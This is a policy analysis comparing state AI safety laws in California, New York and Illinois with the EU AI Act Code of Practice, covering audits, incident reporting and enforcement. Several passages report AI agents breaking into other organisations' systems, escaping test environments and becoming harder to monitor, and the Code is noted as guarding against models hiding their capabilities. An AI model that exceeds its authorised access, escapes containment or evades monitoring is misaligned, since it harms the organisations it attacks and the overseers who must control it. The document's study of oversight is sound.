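The Senate approved an early version of SB 53 by 37 to 0 in May 2025, before the bill contained the framework duty. Senator Scott Wiener added the duty in July, after the governor's working group had published its report. According to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, the new provisions built on the group's "trust, but verify" approach. Legislators narrowed the bill considerably in early September. The Assembly then passed the narrower bill by 59 to 7, and the Senate agreed to it by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

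The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) explains that legislators made the cuts "to address opposition concerns". The main ones were these:

| Subject | Earlier version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits of compliance | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold for a large developer | $100 million | $500 million |
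| Changing which developers the law covers | Attorney General could do so by regulation | Legislature decides, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | No new protection |

The loss of audits matters most to the ministry, because auditors might have found broken promises that no employee reported. But the audits would not have begun until 2030, so keeping them would not have improved enforcement in the law's first four years. The power that legislators took from the attorney general could have mattered sooner. Without that power, if a small company makes a very dangerous model next year, the state will have to pass a new law before it can require a framework from it.

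The cut in penalties probably made little difference to deterrence. In the earlier example, skipping a safeguard was worth $400 million to a company, and a $10 million fine would not have changed its decision either. SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, would have allowed much larger penalties. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, that bill capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the maximum would have been $100 million and then $300 million.

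*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Tran reports that OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against the bill and that Anthropic was the only major developer to support it openly. The narrower approach won over some opponents of SB 1047, including Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI.

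### Is "trust but verify" enough?

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026; lead writer Scott Singer), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, is the fullest defence of the approach. It starts from an "evidence dilemma". Governments that regulate AI too early may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, society may have no protection when serious harm comes. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making companies produce evidence that later laws can use. Companies have most of the technical knowledge, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and then checks their claims.

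This is a good argument for leaving the content of frameworks flexible in 2025, when few people could have said which tests a law should require. It explains less well how SB 53 checks what companies claim. The act makes companies publish reports and gives some employees a safe way to contradict them, but it does not provide for inspectors or auditors to examine the underlying tests. Ziosi and colleagues accept that much remains to be done. They want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

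They know the subject unusually well, but they are too close to the law to be outside judges of whether the approach is working. Singer was a lead writer of the 2025 California report that the law draws on. Some contributors have since taken jobs with organisations that the law affects. One writer moved to the Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and an adviser joined OpenAI.

Critics who find the law too weak focus on how compliance is checked. ARI, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law offers "no systematic way to verify compliance", so the attorney general would have to rely on press reports, tips from employees and suspicion. ARI also quotes Governor Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough".

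ARI is largely right about this. Transparency reports help, because a company that must describe its tests publicly gives outsiders claims to check and risks a fine if it lies. But a company that ran a weak test and described it accurately in general terms might never attract attention. SB 53 therefore looks weakest on the condition in the ministry's chain that concerns the authorities' chance of detecting a breach.

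The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, made the opposite complaint. In a letter that the Office of Senate Floor Analyses reproduces, the group called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and warned that planning for every speculative misuse would take resources from innovation, particularly at start-ups. It also argued that publishing safety details could help competitors and attackers, and that the rules might drive AI development out of California.

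Some of these objections do not fit the law that passed. The letter objects to a threshold based on $100 million of computing costs, which the final text does not contain, and the framework duty does not apply to start-ups with less than $500 million in revenue. The concern about helping attackers is stronger. A company may remove dangerous details but must describe what it removed, as far as security allows, and even a general description of a weak safeguard could help someone defeat it.

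SB 53's sponsors, the Secure AI Project and its allies, told legislators that the requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". If that is correct, the law cannot cost companies much, but its main effect is to stop them from quietly doing less than they do now.

### Changes since the law took effect

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but the break-in did not trigger SB 53's reporting rules. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company asked legislators to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, was the first major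 AI company to call for changes to it.

Newsom had until 30 September to sign the year's bills, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). No amendment to SB 53 along the lines OpenAI proposed appears to have become law by then. In November, Ziosi and colleagues still listed serious incident reporting as something California needed to improve.

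California began to rebuild the outside checks that legislators had removed from SB 53. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a system of independent verification organisations to assess AI models. The system is voluntary and starts on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. The state has until January 2028 to certify the organisations. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), the law adds a separate chapter to the Government Code, so it does not change SB 53's duties or penalties.

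A second law signed the same day, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive, a trade publication, that the framework was a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. For now, a company that would do badly in an assessment can decline it.

Assessors may also find it hard to fund their work independently. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, notes that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 of AI computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. An assessor that depends on such gifts may find it awkward to publish harsh conclusions.

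The legislature is now considering a much larger change. On 7 December 2026, the first day of the new two-year session, Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that large developers would have to publish independently verifiable monthly figures on how they divide their computing power among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. The bill would also cap the computing power that companies use to build more capable systems and give the Office of Emergency Services a role in setting the pace of development.

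On the same day, lawmakers introduced a package of bills that would place a moratorium on self-improving AI and provide for emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The sponsors of Becker's bill include Attorney General Rob Bonta, the only official who can seek penalties under SB 53, as well as Encode and the Secure AI Project, two of SB 53's original sponsors.

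Unlike anything in SB 53, a cap on computing power would bind a company even if it rewrote its own framework. It might also be easier to check than a promise about safeguards, since the bill would require independently verified figures every month. But legislators have only just received the bill and could still weaken it. They removed SB 53's audit requirement and cut its maximum fine by nine-tenths before it reached the governor.

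## New York and Illinois: a supervising office and outside auditors

New York and Illinois copied most of SB 53, including its definitions of a large frontier developer and a catastrophic risk, and each added something California lacks. New York's RAISE Act sets up a permanent office that can write rules. Illinois' S.B. 315 makes large companies hire an independent auditor every year. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, thinks the three laws look like "an intentionally coordinated set". The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so until then the ministry has to judge them by their wording and by how the states are preparing.

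### The version New York gave up

New York's legislature passed a much stricter RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, according to *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2025). ARI says this version required companies to have reasonable safety protocols, cybersecurity and safeguards, in addition to the ban on unreasonably risky releases. A court could have found a company's precautions too weak even if the company had fully followed its own framework, a power that SB 53 does not give courts.

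The June version also covered companies based on their spending instead of their revenue. According to a summary on Granted AI, it applied to any company that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such training. That would have included the well-funded start-ups without revenue that SB 53 excuses from writing a framework. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalties at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

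Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her objection was reasonable, because companies would have had to guess what a judge might later call unreasonable. But regulators often clarify a vague standard with detailed rules, and the final version created a regulator but deleted the standard that most needed such rules.

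The amendment that Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 repealed and replaced the June text. It adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the two maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The lower fines are the smaller loss, since even $30 million is small compared with what a company might gain by skipping a safeguard.

### An office that can write rules

The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* puts an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, in charge of carrying it out. The state has named the office the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT.

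Under section 1428, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with DIGIT. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts for officials. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the past five years, while a publicly traded one lists only owners of 50% or more. Companies must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model's owner changes or the information changes materially.

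None of this concerns safety, so the statement is closer to a registration than a licence. The section does not let DIGIT reject a company because its model is dangerous. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. But DIGIT must publish a list of the companies that have filed, so a foreign official can see which developers accept that the law covers them.

Large developers also collectively pay DIGIT's operating costs, a source of funding that California's enforcers lack. This should protect the office from some budget disputes, though the state still decides how many people it employs.

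Section 1429 gives DIGIT its most important power, which is to adopt rules to implement the act. DIGIT may also consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, such as providing information after an incident or sending frameworks to the office. It has broad power over what companies disclose but much less over how they act. DIGIT could probably require companies to present their test results in a standard form. If it set a maximum level of danger for new models, a company could argue in court that nothing in the act supports such a rule.

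California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject in its framework, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. The two states list the same subjects, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the required frameworks identical. But DIGIT could use this small difference in wording to issue a rule on how much detail is enough, which would make it harder for a company to promise only "appropriate safeguards".

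DIGIT might also be able to get earlier warning of changes to a company's framework. New York copied the clause that gives a company 30 days to publish a changed framework, but DIGIT could try to require companies to send it any new version before they start following that version. Companies would argue that this requirement contradicts the 30-day clause, and a court might agree.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to DIGIT within 72 hours of determining that one has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it. California allows 15 days, and both deadlines apply only to the same short list of incidents. The shorter deadline would help a ministry abroad only if it received the reports, and the act lets DIGIT decide whether to pass them to "other governmental entities". *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan,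 2026) suggests sending them to other US states through a secure platform that financial regulators already have.

Section 1425 limits the act to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. Any model that New Yorkers can use online should qualify, wherever its developer is based. A model that a company uses only in its California offices, or offers only abroad, may fall outside the act. This gap could matter because companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them.

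The act also does not protect employees who report dangers, so they must rely on other laws. In September 2026 the office of Attorney General Letitia James publicised a portal where technology workers can report dangerous and potentially illegal AI development, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). The portal does not itself protect workers from being dismissed for using it.

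New York is still hiring the staff to do this. Spangler reports that on 21 September Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire, a deputy director who had headed compliance at an AI security company. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) adds that DIGIT opened registration on 10 November and that James announced a separate enforcement unit a week later, with hiring under way. DIGIT can penalise a company that fails to register or pay its share, but only the attorney general can sue a company for breaking its safety framework.

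### An auditor every year

Governor JB Pritzker signed S.B. 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require yearly outside audits of AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* imposes the duty from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after a company first counts as a large frontier developer if that is later.

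The company chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make any payment depend on the audit's result. Section 10(d) does not require the state to approve or license the auditor.

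The auditor checks whether the company has complied with section 10, which requires it to publish and follow a framework, issue transparency reports, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in section 15, so an auditor could give a company a clean report without checking whether it had told the state about every incident.

Auditors get access to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act. This improves on SB 53, which gives nobody a routine right to read the unredacted text. To protect secrets, a company may make auditors work on its premises and restrict their note-taking and copying.

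The auditor's report must state whether the company has "substantially complied" and describe any material deviation, with the reason for it and recommendations. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough authority. The lead auditor signs the report, which explains the method, the kinds of information the auditor reviewed and any conflicts of interest so that readers can judge the audit.

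Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. The state seems to get little more than the public does. The company sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The act allows redactions even when these offices ask for access. However, another clause exempts unredacted reports they hold from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected the state to have some. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, and the first public reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

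S.B. 315 also differs from the RAISE Act in smaller ways. It protects employees who raise safety concerns and gives them confidential channels, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The maximum penalties match New York's, and only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

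| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to follow a published framework begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes | None in the act | Yes |

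### A regulator or an auditor?

If the company that promised to have outsiders test its virus filter releases the model without those tests and says nothing, an Illinois auditor should discover this, because the auditor can ask for the test records. The ministry would later read about a material deviation in a signed report. DIGIT would not have the test records unless it had made a rule requiring companies to send them.

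If the company instead rewrites its framework before the release and publishes the change on time, the auditor would have to report that it complied. DIGIT could not forbid the change, but it could require companies to report such changes in more detail, or perhaps sooner.

The argument for the regulator is that AI changes faster than statutes do. ARI criticises SB 53 because it "lacks updateability", and says a federal law should let agencies set formal standards and enforce them. John Bailey, who compares the three state laws in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), draws a more cautious conclusion from the pace of change, that mandated transparency is the right starting point because prescriptive rules cannot keep up. DIGIT's powers mostly concern what companies disclose, so they fit Bailey's position better than ARI's. An office that can update its reporting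 rules without waiting for the legislature also avoids part of the problem Bailey describes.

DIGIT may never use those powers, however. Under the act it "may" make rules but does not have to, so a future governor could leave the office inactive without repealing anything. DIGIT could also become too close to the companies, which fund it, know far more about the technology and may offer its staff their next jobs. Outsiders would struggle to notice this problem, which economists call regulatory capture, because the incident reports and risk summaries that DIGIT receives are confidential. The act requires it to publish only the list of registered companies and, from 2028, a yearly report with anonymised information about incidents.

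An audit gives outsiders more specific information, in a yearly document about a named company from someone who has seen its internal records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that public transparency is not enough for this, because many safety details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. It proposes four levels of assurance, from audits over a limited period to continuous checks designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Illinois' yearly audit looks closer to the lowest level.

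Auditor independence is one of its weak points. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee is fixed, and the phrase "substantially complied" leaves room for leniency. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that the government must approve private assessors and keep the authority to act when they fail. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would take a different approach by having the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, check every year whether AI auditors remain independent of the industry.

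Critics also worry that the audit is too narrow. Illinois auditors check only whether a company, whatever its size, follows its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could receive an excellent report every year. The Foundation for American Innovation criticises a similar audit in the federal bill because the auditor would certify compliance without closely judging the framework's merits. For "very large" developers, however, the bill would require licensed organisations to judge whether safety practices are adequate.

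In the earlier invented example, the law raised the ministry's confidence to about 64%. Even auditors who caught every breach would raise it only to about 69%, because the authorities might still fail to punish the company and the law might not cover the danger. Publishing the audit reports might help further, since a hospital can cancel its contract after reading one, whether or not the attorney general sues.

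The audit is still the better addition for the ministry over the next few years because it is compulsory and should produce evidence about individual companies. Most of the value of New York's office, DIGIT, depends on rules it has not yet written. Over a longer period DIGIT could matter more, because it can press companies for clearer promises, while an auditor has to assess the promises as written.

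The two approaches would also work well together. A company will probably publish one framework for all three states, so if DIGIT forces it to be more specific, Illinois' auditors will have more definite promises to check. California may try to combine the two approaches itself. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 Governor Newsom proposed mandatory third-party oversight and baseline safety standards for developers. If the legislature agrees, auditors there could test a company against minimum standards that the company cannot rewrite.

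## The EU Code of Practice: a voluntary code tied to binding law

The European Union already has something like the minimum standards that Newsom wants for California. Its AI Act places binding safety duties on companies that sell the most capable models in Europe, and its Code of Practice describes one way to meet those duties. Most of these companies are American, so the EU faces much the same problem as the ministry. But the EU controls access to a market of about 450 million people, and few other governments can match that.

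### A binding law and an optional way to comply

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Article 53 requires these companies to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable ones. Companies must test these models, including by attacking their safeguards. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware against cyberattacks.

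The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. It sets no minimum revenue, so a start-up that California excuses from writing a framework could have all four duties in Europe. CSIS notes that the EU can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk. The Code's drafters expected only 5 to 15 companies to be covered. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

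Article 55 is short and does not specify how much testing is enough. Article 56 therefore provides for codes of practice that fill in the detail. Independent experts appointed by the Commission, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, spent nine months writing the Code. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last is relevant only to companies whose models pose systemic risk.

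A company that signs the Code can follow it to show that it complies with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance another way. But the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) says that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. In principle, the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, could decide that a company had followed every measure and still broken Article 55. That decision would be hard to justify, because the Commission has endorsed the Code as adequate.

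Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, offer companies stronger protection than the code. Under Article 55(2), a company that meets such a standard is presumed to have fulfilled the duties the standard covers, so the regulator has to show otherwise. No harmonised standard for the Article 55 duties appears to exist yet.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still meet every duty in Article 55. It has to show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means", which probably involves writing its own procedures and defending them one by one. A signatory that later abandoned the Code would be in the same position. These remaining legal duties are the main difference from the Seoul commitments, which a company could drop without breaking any law.

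Breaking the Code is not in itself an offence, and the law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Code creates no new legal obligations. If a signatory skipped the outside evaluation that the Code calls for, the AI Office would have to argue that this made the company's testing too weak to satisfy Article 55. The company could reply that the Act itself does not require outside evaluators. Signing could still affect the size of a fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets one.

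### Who signed

The Commission's list names 21 companies that signed the whole Code and one that signed only the safety chapter.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, LINAGORA, Pleias, Fastweb, Domyn, Almawave, Dweve, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
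| Signed only the safety chapter | xAI |
| Not on the list | Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu.ai and others |

The list of signatories has shrunk from the 26 that Kroet (2025) initially reported. Many of the remaining companies are small developers whose models probably fall below the systemic-risk threshold, so the safety chapter matters to far fewer companies than are on the list. Still, the chapter covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which make most of the leading American models.

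No leading Chinese developer has signed the Code. Those that offer models with systemic risk in Europe have the same duties as OpenAI, but they have not told the AI Office that they will meet those duties as the Code describes. The ministry therefore knows much less about what a Chinese company has committed to do.

### From a danger to a release decision

The company in the California example wants to release its virus model before the safety filter is ready. If it has signed the Code, it must take the following steps before releasing the model in Europe.

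The Code first requires the company to write a safety framework that sets out risk tiers and the safeguards for each tier. The framework must also include an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached. The framework must be "state-of-the-art", which the Code defines as going beyond accepted best practice. The company has to finalise it at least two weeks before putting the model on the market.

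Next, the company identifies the model's systemic risks. It must always consider four of them:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of human control over the model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The company must also look for other risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights. The entry on cyberattacks includes attacks that people direct, so it covers an attack by a criminal gang, which California's definition of catastrophic risk may not cover. For each risk, the company describes how the harm could happen and estimates its probability and severity.

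The estimates rest partly on tests of the model. Testers must try at least as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as a real attacker would, and must reduce the chance that the model hides what it can do. They should have access, where appropriate, to a version with as few safeguards as possible. Under the Code, 20 business days is enough time for most tests.

Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The first applies if the model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process or was on sale before the Code appeared. This exception should seldom apply to a new leading model, because its scores on relevant tests must be no higher than the older model's, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. The second applies if the company searches early and cannot find anyone qualified. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty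 when it judges the risk, but one that offered evaluators unattractive terms might easily qualify for this exception.

The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail. If the risks are not acceptable, it has to withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess the risks again before going ahead. The company still sets the tiers and decides what counts as acceptable, as it does in California, but it has to justify those choices in detail to a regulator. If it released the virus model without the filter, it would need to explain why the risk of a novice using that model was acceptable.

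The Code also sets a minimum for protecting model weights. Companies must plan for attacks by insiders and by outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. A foreign intelligence service can spend far more. Companies must also consider other attackers they expect, so the Code may require protection against intelligence services, but it does not specify how much.

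Finally, the company sends the AI Office a model report by the time of release. In it, the company explains why the risks are acceptable and gives the results of all relevant tests, with at least five random samples of the model's responses from each test. The company also describes the safeguards, their limitations, and how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. Only national security law can justify removing anything from the AI Office's copy.

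The company does not have to wait for approval before releasing a model. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it first sends an interim report that justifies the release. A model could then be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office saw the test results.

### Incidents and changes to the framework

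After release, the company must keep watching for signs that its risk assessment was wrong. It must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, and it may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules. For its most capable models, it normally has to update the report at least every six months.

The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. A company has two days after learning of its model's involvement if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It has 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The Code counts the theft of model weights as a cybersecurity breach, so a company must report it even if nobody has been hurt, unlike in California.

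The rules on revising a framework are also tighter. A signatory must send the AI Office an unredacted copy of any new version within five business days of approving it, with a record of what changed and why. It must review the framework at least once a year, and sooner after a serious incident that casts doubt on it. Under the Code, unlike SB 53, a company that weakened its framework to keep up with a rival would have to show that the new version was still state-of-the-art and that the risks remained acceptable.

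| Subject | California SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Company describes its approach | Required, with two exceptions |
| Condition for release | Whatever the framework says | Company must find the risks acceptable, with a safety margin |
| Protection of weights | Company describes its approach | Minimum type of attacker and a list of security aims |
| Test results | Published summary | Detailed report to the AI Office |
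| Revised framework | Any content that covers the listed subjects | Must remain state-of-the-art |

The Code gives the public less information than it gives the regulator. Companies have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive details. A ministry outside the EU may therefore benefit from the AI Office's scrutiny without being able to see what the Office found.

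### The powers that began in August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It can now demand information, evaluate models and order changes. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, and the Commission can impose it without going to court first (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The 7% figure in some news reports applies to other parts of the Act. A company can challenge a fine in the EU's courts.

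The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) explains how an evaluation would work. The Commission can require access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, including at least the access the company gives its own employees. It can make the company switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators were testing. It may also appoint outside experts, and must consider any contracts they had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months when judging their independence.

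Detecting a breach is one of the conditions in the ministry's chain, and these powers are much better for it than SB 53 because the Commission can run its own tests. If the virus company had described a weak test in reassuring terms, European evaluators could repeat the test properly.

The Commission can also temporarily keep a model off the market before a case is finished, if there is an urgent risk of serious harm and early evidence that a company has broken the Act. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, these procedural rules entered into force on 10 August 2026. They give the Commission five years from a breach to impose a fine.

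### What the AI Office has done so far

Before August, the AI Office depended largely on companies' cooperation. *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (Landauro, 2026) reported in May that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a model, while the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times without yet discussing access. That spring, a Commission spokesman told reporters that once its powers began, the EU would get access to Anthropic's Mythos model "if needed", according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance.

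In July, OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily told the Commission, before telling the public, that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. In *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026), Borak counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission did not name them. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that some developers had received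 no request because they were already in close contact with officials.

The Commission's public language then became tougher. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 9 October, the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss incidents in which people had lost control of models.

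By mid-October, the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) adds that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Officials wanted to know, among other things, whether the companies ran their models in environments the models could not escape.

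In November, the Commission followed up with both companies, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Officials also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

By early December, the AI Office had announced no compulsory model evaluations, fines or orders to restrict sales. Four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case against a large company, so this does not show that the AI Office is unwilling to act. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* also says that the AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use its powers if those are not enough. The ministry has good evidence that the AI Office will ask questions and follow them up, but none yet that it will punish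 anyone.

Staffing may limit what the AI Office can do. Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. That is five times the eight people whom California's justice department expected to need, but the Code's drafters had called for 100 in the safety unit alone. A panel of 60 independent scientists also advises the AI Office. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups argue that the strictest duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

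### Market access as leverage

A ministry that relies on SB 53 depends on California to enforce a promise for the benefit of people elsewhere. The EU doesn't depend on California or Washington, because it enforces its own law against foreign companies to protect its own residents, and it can stop companies that ignore the law from selling in Europe. Schelling's third party could be paid to cancel the bet, but if the EU excused a company from the law, it would be giving up its own residents' protection.

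How much this costs the company depends on what the Commission does. In the earlier invented example, a company gained $400 million by skipping a safeguard on a model that earned $100 million a week. If a fifth of those sales were in the EU, a later order removing the model from the EU market would cost the company $20 million a week and take 20 weeks to cancel the gain. A maximum fine of $1.5 billion would cost it much more. The order would become the bigger threat if it also covered the company's other models or lasted for years.

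Countries outside the EU get some benefit from the code, but it gives them no leverage. Companies often find it cheaper to sell one product everywhere than a separate version in each market, a pattern known as the Brussels effect. The effect should be strongest for safeguards that are hard to vary by country. Better protection for a model's weights helps everyone, because a thief anywhere would be after the same file. Changes the company makes to the model during training also help everyone. But the company could run a strict filter on dangerous requests for users in Paris and a weaker one for users elsewhere.

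The Act also defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU market, so the AI Office has little reason to pursue a danger that affects only the ministry's country. This should not matter much for viruses and most hacking tools, because a model that threatened the ministry's hospitals would threaten European ones too.

A second enforcer is valuable even if it is no more reliable than the first. In the ministry's invented chain, one law had a 27% chance of holding the company to its promise, which raised the ministry's confidence from 50% to about 64%. If the European law has the same 27% chance and fails for unrelated reasons, there is about a 47% chance that at least one law holds the company to its promise, and the ministry's confidence rises to about 73%. The real gain is probably smaller, because some problems could make both laws fail. For example, a company might hide a failed test from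 both regulators.

The EU has leverage only over companies that want to sell in Europe. A developer could keep a model out of the EU and sell it elsewhere, and criminals could still use it from abroad to attack European hospitals. A Chinese developer that publishes its model weights for free and earns nothing in Europe has little to lose, and a recall could not retrieve copies already downloaded.

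The company's home government can also take the choice away. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered a block on access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for non-US citizens. The EU cannot threaten to exclude a model while the US government is already withholding it.

### Models that never reach the market

The AI Act's duties depend mainly on a company placing a model on the market, so they may not cover models it is still testing or uses only internally. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model is on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exclusion covers the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, because the models escaped during tests.

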